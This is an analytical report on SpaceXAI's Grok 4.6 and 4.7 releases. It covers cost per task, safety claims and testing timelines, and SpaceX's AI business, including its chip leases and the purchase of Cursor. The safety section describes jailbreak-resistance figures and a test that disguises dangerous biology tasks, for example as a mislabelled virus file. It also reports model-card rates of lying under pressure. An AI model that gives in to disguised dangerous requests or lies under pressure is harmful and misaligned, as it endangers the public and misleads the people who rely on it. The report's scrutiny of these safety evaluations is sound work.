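Higher effort could explain the doubling just as well. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per index task at low effort and $10.04 at max. If each of the four steps between them multiplies the cost by the same factor, that factor is about 1.8. The step from high to xhigh might then explain nearly all of the cost difference between the two Groks, and a customer who kept Grok 4.7 at high might pay little more than before. Neither SpaceXAI nor Artificial Analysis appears to have published the cost per task of both models at the same effort and index version.

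The cost per index task rose even more between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, from $0.31 in July to $0.84 in August. This comparison is fairer because both models were apparently tested at high effort. Artificial Analysis wrote in August that SpaceXAI had raised the price of stored input from $0.30 to $0.50 per million tokens, but its July article had already listed $0.50. Even if the price did rise, that could have increased the cost per task by at most two-thirds. The rest of the 2.7-fold increase must have come mainly from using more tokens.

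Grok's low token price didn't always make it cheaper to use than its rivals. On version 5, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, while Grok 4.6 scored 31 at $4.68.

### Safeguards and safety tests

SpaceXAI called Grok 4.7 the strongest model it had tested at refusing dangerous requests and resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). As evidence, it reported that Grok 4.7 scored 62.4% on a biosafety test by LatchBio, a biology software company, and let through 3.3% of risky cybersecurity prompts.

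Grok 4.7's biosafety score is barely an improvement on Grok 4.6's. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published three weeks before Grok 4.7 came out, reported that Grok 4.6 averaged 62.1% on LatchBio's refusal test, already the best result of any model. The test mixes ordinary biology tasks with 46 dangerous ones disguised as ordinary research, for example by mislabelling a file that contains a virus. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of dangerous tasks a model refuses and the share of ordinary tasks it completes. It stays low if either share is low, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

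Grok 4.6, the best model on this test, refused 59.2% of the disguised dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the ordinary ones. Refusing one more of the 46 dangerous tasks every time would have raised its combined score by about 1.2 points, four times Grok 4.7's reported gain. SpaceXAI did not say how Grok 4.7's combined score of 62.4% divides between refusals and completed work.

LatchBio reported that the version of Grok 4.6 customers were using after the launch was a "significant improvement" on versions it had tested earlier. It attributed nearly all refusals to the model itself rather than to separate filters. If any of the earlier versions had been on sale, SpaceXAI changed the model's behaviour between numbered releases.

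The cybersecurity figure comes from HackerBench, SpaceXAI's own test. On version 0.2, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of risky requests, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.7 complied with 3.3% on version 0.3, so the drop may partly reflect different prompts. SpaceXAI also decides which requests count as risky and can train its models to refuse that kind of request. An outside test would be better evidence, particularly for the comparison with rivals.

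Readers can check such claims against the longer list of results in Grok 4.6's model card, which shows that safety doesn't improve evenly from one release to the next.

| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in to standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Answered harmful requests in general | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Gave in to attacks in the StrongREJECT test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
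| Lied under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Failed to handle self-harm requests properly | 0.50% | 0.84% |

All of these rates are low, but three of the five got worse in 35 days. A launch announcement that reported only the first two would have been misleading.

SpaceXAI does not appear to have published a model card for Grok 4.7, although xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Grok 4 came out in July 2025 without a card. A year later, SpaceXAI published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* six days after releasing the model. It published the Grok 4.6 card on launch day, but corrected four sets of results five days later, including those for HackerBench and self-harm.

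The missing card matters more for Grok 4.7 than it would have for Grok 4.6, because the base model is new. xAI (2025) wrote a safety framework for catastrophic risks to comply with California's AI transparency law, and SpaceXAI uses it to limit how much a model may know about making biological and chemical weapons. Grok 4.6 scored below those limits with its safeguards switched off. A larger base trained on more recent data could know more, so that result may not hold for Grok 4.7. SpaceXAI may well have repeated the tests on Grok 4.7, but its launch announcement doesn't report any results.

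### What can happen in 40 days

Automated tests fit easily into a 40-day interval because a developer can run thousands of prompts in parallel. Even the long tasks in the Intelligence Index took Grok 4.6 about 13 minutes each on average.

However, SpaceXAI had much less than 40 days to test the finished Grok 4.7. Any further training to correct the fault Musk reported on 11 September had to fit into the last ten days before release, along with the final tests. SpaceXAI could have tested earlier versions for weeks, but LatchBio's experience with Grok 4.6 shows how much refusals can differ between versions of one model.

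Careful outside analysis can take weeks. LatchBio published its analysis of Grok 4.6 on 1 September, 20 days after the model's release and 20 days before Grok 4.7 replaced it. At that pace, half of a model's time as the flagship passes before outsiders finish assessing its safety, and SpaceXAI has little time to use their findings in the next model. Outside testing before release would avoid this delay. SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without safeguards and reported that they confirmed its own cybersecurity results, but it didn't name them or say how long they had.

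The Grok 4.7 announcement mentions only that selected cybersecurity partners had begun getting access to the model's offensive abilities for defence research. It doesn't say whether any of them had the model before 21 September, or whether a government agency tested it before customers could use it.

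## What the business record says about SpaceXAI's strategy

SpaceX's AI revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, mostly because it began renting chips to other AI developers. Its accounts combine this rent with Grok's sales, so they don't directly show whether frequent releases won customers. They do show what SpaceX bought, what it built and what it was willing to rent to a competitor, which helps in judging four explanations for the release pace.

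### What SpaceX told investors

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported three weeks before the listing that SpaceX was presenting itself to investors largely as an AI company. In its listing documents, SpaceX estimated its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI. A total addressable market is what all sellers could earn if every possible customer bought, so it isn't a forecast of one company's sales. SpaceX's AI business took in $3.2 billion in 2025, about 1/8,000 of its estimate for the AI market.

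Business applications made up $22.7 trillion of the AI estimate. SpaceX put infrastructure at $2.4 trillion, consumer subscriptions at $760 billion and digital advertising at $600 billion. The summer Grok models, built for coding and office work, targeted the largest of these markets. But infrastructure has brought in most of the money so far.

In its filing of 1 June, SpaceX also promoted its speed, writing that it had achieved "one of the fastest iteration cycles in the industry" and that owning its data centres let it train and improve models faster and more cheaply. As evidence, it cited four major Grok versions since November 2023, which is not obviously fast for 31 months. The 35-day and 40-day intervals came after the filing.

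In the same document, SpaceX warned that the strategy of its AI business was "still developing". There may have been no single settled plan behind the releases.

### Revenue, losses and spending

The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, of SpaceX's AI segment, which the company now calls "Super Intelligence". The segment includes the social network X and the rented-out data centres as well as Grok.

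| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.20 | −6.36 | 12.7 |
| January to March 2026 | 0.82 | −2.47 | 7.7 |
| April to June 2026 | 2.56 | −1.26 | 15.8 |
| July to September 2026 | 7.56 | Probably a profit | 16.4 |

The first two rows come from the listing documents. The second-quarter revenue is from Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026), the loss is from SiliconANGLE (2026), and the capital spending is from Fortune (2026). The third-quarter figures are from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

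The AI business's third-quarter profit is an inference. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, and its Connectivity segment, mostly Starlink, made $2.37 billion. That leaves about $0.42 billion for AI and rockets together. The rocket business had lost $542 million in the second quarter. If it lost a similar amount in the third, AI made nearly $1 billion.

Despite this profit, the AI segment spent about $40 billion on data centres and chips in the first nine months of 2026, while taking in $10.9 billion. Most of that spending has yet to reduce profits, because accountants spread the cost over several years. The spending is strong evidence that SpaceX is committed to AI, but weaker evidence that it is committed to Grok, because tenants use the same data centres.

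### Renting chips to Anthropic and Google

In May, Anthropic agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's main data centres. It pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower rate in May and June. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029. Google is paying more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic, perhaps because it is getting newer hardware.

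SpaceXAI can't train or run Grok on the chips that Anthropic is using. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, Anthropic's chips need about 0.5 to 0.65 gigawatts. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity by mid-year, according to SiliconANGLE, so Anthropic was renting roughly a third to almost half of it.

Training a base model probably costs SpaceX little in lost rent. At Anthropic's rate, 30,000 chips would earn about $240 million in nine weeks, which is small next to the $16 billion SpaceX spends on equipment each quarter. Replacing Anthropic's rent with Grok sales would be much harder. At Grok 4.7's reported cost of $3.74 per Intelligence Index task, customers would have to run about 334 million such tasks a month to match the rent of $1.25 billion. SpaceXAI would still have to find those customers, whereas Anthropic has already signed a contract.

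SpaceX kept building its own models while renting many chips to Anthropic, a stronger rival. In May, it wrote that Grok 5 was training at Colossus II and that it had enough capacity for both its own models and Anthropic. It then released three flagships in 75 days. Some observers had concluded in May that Musk was giving up on building leading models, since the rental looked like a retreat and he announced that month that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company. When the first of the three flagships came out, The Information called SpaceX "late to the party" but concluded that it was "still trying to build a regular AI business".

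The sceptics better predicted where the money would come from. In the second quarter, a single unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. That is about $1.5 billion, or roughly 60% of the AI segment's revenue. In *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, an October report carried by KSL, Reuters compared the AI business to a cloud provider rather than an AI laboratory and said rivals had so far overshadowed Grok.

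After the first three months, either side can end the Anthropic agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can therefore take the chips back for Grok, but the notice period is longer than the eight or nine weeks between its recent base models. SpaceX would also lose about $15 billion a year in rent. Because Anthropic can leave too, much of SpaceX's AI income depends on a competitor's decisions.

Anthropic's lease didn't visibly slow Grok's releases in the summer. The long wait for Grok 4.8 coincided with the start of Google's lease, but Musk blamed the wait partly on a software rewrite, and no published source links it to a chip shortage.

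### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

Cursor gives SpaceXAI detailed records of how programmers work, as well as a large group of customers who might use Grok. In the listing documents, SpaceX said it valued users' prompts, their successive attempts at a piece of code and their decisions about software design.

These records are unusually useful for training because they include judgements of the model's output, whereas code published online usually shows only the finished result. When a programmer asks for a change, the model proposes one, and the programmer accepts, edits or rejects it. Automated tests may then show whether the code works. Without these records, SpaceXAI would have to pay experts or build a grader to judge the output.

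Frequent releases could make the data more valuable, because each new model makes different mistakes and users' corrections show the developer what to fix next. SpaceXAI has not said that it schedules releases for this reason.

SpaceX didn't need to own Cursor to get its data. Under the April agreement, SpaceX supplied Cursor with computing capacity, and the two companies worked together to improve models, including Grok. Ownership gave SpaceX lasting control of the data and customers and kept them away from rivals.

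Giving up its option to buy Cursor would itself have cost SpaceX $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for deferred services. After the listing, SpaceX would have had to pay this in cash, whereas it bought Cursor with shares. The extra cost of buying the company was therefore closer to $50 billion than $60 billion, which is still a very large bet on coding.

Cursor brought in $608 million between 14 August, when the deal closed, and the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). At that rate it would take in about $4.6 billion a year, and SpaceX paid roughly 13 times that for the company.

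Cursor's customers can also use rivals' models, and Cursor presumably pays the rivals for that use, so not all of this revenue comes from Grok. SpaceX can keep more of the money when a customer chooses Grok, which gives it a good reason to keep improving Grok at coding even if Cursor gains no new customers.

On 30 November, SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build", the name of SpaceXAI's existing command-line programming tool (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The older tool now runs on Cursor's harness too. The command-line tool supports models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open-weight models (AlternativeTo, 2026, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*). OpenAI had planned to cut off access to its models on 12 November but extended access without announcing a new end date.

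The new name carries a risk. Developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between AI models (Ehsan, 2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*). If OpenAI withdraws and some developers leave, SpaceX will lose their coding data as well as their subscriptions.

### Whether the releases won customers

All three summer models came out in the third quarter, so any jump in demand should appear in that quarter's revenue. EconoTimes reports that SpaceX named greater use of Grok as one of the main reasons for revenue growth, along with new cloud agreements and Cursor. But SpaceX didn't publish a separate figure for Grok, and the figures it did publish allow for a wide range of estimates of Grok's contribution.

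| Source of third-quarter AI revenue | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rent | 3.75 | Three months at the full fee |
| Cursor, from 14 August | 0.61 | Reported |
| Advertising | 0.54 | Reported |
| Everything else | 2.66 | Remainder |

The last row includes Grok subscriptions, other companies' use of Grok in their software, other income from X, and rent from other tenants. So if Anthropic paid the full fee throughout, Grok earned at most about $2.7 billion outside Cursor.

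The true figure is probably much lower. The whole AI segment took in only $818 million in the first quarter, before the Anthropic lease. If advertising revenue was about the same then as in the third quarter, everything else brought in about $280 million. Even if Grok's sales have doubled or tripled since then, they would account for only a small part of the $2.66 billion. Most of it more likely came from other tenants or a larger lease to Anthropic.

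SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features as of March 2026, up 31% from 89 million in December. That growth came before the fast summer releases. Many of these people probably use Grok for free on X, which doesn't necessarily run the newest flagship model.

Cloud listings also provide little evidence of demand. Amazon and Google both added Grok 4.6 to their platforms within nine days of its launch, so they evidently thought it worth offering. But cloud companies list many models, and a listing doesn't show how much customers use the model.

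A business that adopted Grok in the summer may have done so because of the frequent releases, the low token price or better coding, or because Grok was the default in a tool it already used. To let readers separate these effects, SpaceXAI would need to publish weekly token sales for each model and the number of customers who stayed after trying a new model. Without such figures, the claim that frequent releases won customers is plausible but unproven.

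### Catching up with overlapping training runs

In its listing documents, SpaceX describes SpaceXAI as moving fast enough to overtake its rivals. Musk describes it the same way, and he planned a new model every month. By this account, SpaceXAI started late and is training several models at once to catch up.

SpaceXAI's steady series of larger base models, with overlapping training, is good evidence that the company is not content to follow the leaders. If it were, it could have refined one base model for much longer at far lower cost.

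The main evidence against the view that SpaceXAI cares only about catching up is that it leases hundreds of thousands of chips to Anthropic, one of the two developers it was chasing. The lease is still compatible with a serious attempt to catch up if SpaceXAI couldn't yet use all its chips well, or needed the rent to pay for more. 凤凰网 reports that the company plans to add 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, about seven times what it had in mid-2026.

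If this explanation is right, larger base models should keep arriving about every two months, and the gap in test scores should shrink. SpaceXAI should also take back chips it has rented out if it runs short.

### Selling near-leading ability cheaply to businesses

SpaceXAI markets Grok to businesses as a bargain, saying its tokens cost at most half as much as those of comparable models. SpaceX told investors that it expects the companies with the cheapest computing to win in the long run, because cheaper tokens allow more training and longer reasoning, which attract more users.

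SpaceXAI kept Grok's token price the same when it moved to a larger base model, and focused on coding, office work and law. Frequent releases suit a low-priced supplier because customers quickly leave a model that is slightly behind the best once a rival cuts its price.

The advantage was already narrowing by the time Grok 4.7 came out. OpenAI matched its input price the next day, and GPT-6.1 Sol later completed Intelligence Index tasks better and more cheaply than Grok 4.6. It is also unclear whether SpaceX has found the broad range of business customers it described to investors. The analyst Craig Moffett, quoted by EconoTimes, argues that the AI boom ultimately needs customers outside the technology sector. SpaceX's known AI tenants (Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI) are all in that sector, as are most of Cursor's users.

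A company following this strategy should keep prices low and try to reduce the number of tokens its models use per task. It should be willing to forgo a larger base model when a cheaper refinement would sell just as well. A large price rise with Grok 4.8 or Grok 5 would be strong evidence that SpaceXAI is not following this strategy.

### Combining SpaceX's data, chips and customers

SpaceX described the Cursor agreement as part of a plan to "vertically integrate compute infrastructure, models, and applications", which means owning the stages of the business from data centres to the programs people use. 凤凰网 interprets the Grok Build rename in the same way.

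The purchase of Cursor is the best evidence for this explanation. SpaceX already had access to Cursor's data through a partnership and paid tens of billions of dollars more to own the company. SpaceX also plans to make its own chips with Tesla and Intel.

However, integration hasn't given Grok a clear lead. A rival's model still scored higher than Grok 4.7 on Cursor's own test, and there is no evidence yet that SpaceX's rocket data improved Grok. Doing everything in-house can also slow releases, as happened when the software rewrite delayed Grok 4.8. And SpaceX still sells rivals' models in Grok Build and rents chips to those rivals, so it isn't reserving these advantages for Grok.

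Under this strategy, new models should reach SpaceX's own products first and improve most at the work those products record, especially coding. The time between releases would depend on how quickly useful data accumulates, and could lengthen whenever SpaceXAI rebuilds part of its system. Musk's plan to release Grok 4.8 first to a limited group of Grok Bot users is consistent with this strategy, but a company cautiously testing any unfinished model would do the same.

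### Showing investors progress after the listing

Investor coverage suggests a motive for releasing models quickly, but doesn't show that SpaceXAI acted on it. By early August, SpaceX's shares had fallen by about half from their peak of $211 shortly after the listing, and Fortune linked the fall in technology shares to concern about AI spending. Releasing a new Grok eight days after the company's first quarterly results could help show investors what its AI spending was producing.

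The purchase of Cursor gave SpaceX a specific reason to want a higher share price that week. Under the terms in the listing documents, the higher its average share price over the seven trading days before completion, the fewer shares it had to hand over. Grok 4.6 came out on the sixth of those days. If the launch raised the price by 1% on the last two days, SpaceX would have saved about $170 million worth of shares.

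The timing is probably a coincidence, since Musk had earlier forecast that Grok 4.6 would come out around 7 August. Training dates also suggest that investor pressure was not the main cause. SpaceXAI finished the base for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 before the June listing, and had very likely begun the one for Grok 4.7 by then. Investors could have influenced when the company released these models, but not its decision to start training them.

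Releasing more models doesn't ease investors' main worry either, because training them adds to the spending. The revenue that beat forecasts in October came mostly from rent. Gerut reports that an agreement prevents Musk from selling his SpaceX shares until 2027, so he couldn't profit quickly from a brief rise in the share price.

So far, SpaceXAI's launches haven't clustered just before quarterly results or share sales, when they would be expected if investors set the schedule. Grok 4.6 came after the August results, and SpaceXAI's log lists no new flagship in the four weeks before the 20 October results. Musk's forecasts are better evidence of an effort to impress investors than the releases are.

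### How far the business record narrows the choice

The four explanations are compatible. SpaceXAI could be trying to catch up by using Cursor's data, selling the resulting models cheaply because they are not yet the best, and announcing each one with investors in mind. This combination could produce intervals of 35 and then 40 days.

The business record makes it hard to argue that SpaceXAI had given up on leading models, since it would then have had little reason to keep training larger base models. It is also hard to argue that the company released models mainly for show, since it would not then have spent so much on Cursor. It is much harder to tell whether its strategy was catching up, low prices or integration, because all three require new models, more chips and access to programmers.

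A shortage of chips would force SpaceX to choose between training Grok and renting out computing capacity. If it ended the Anthropic lease to train Grok, that would be strong evidence that catching up mattered more to it than rent. If it delayed a new base model to keep its tenants, building leading models would look like the lower priority. SpaceX has had the right to end the lease since about August, but it was still adding cloud customers as of its October results.
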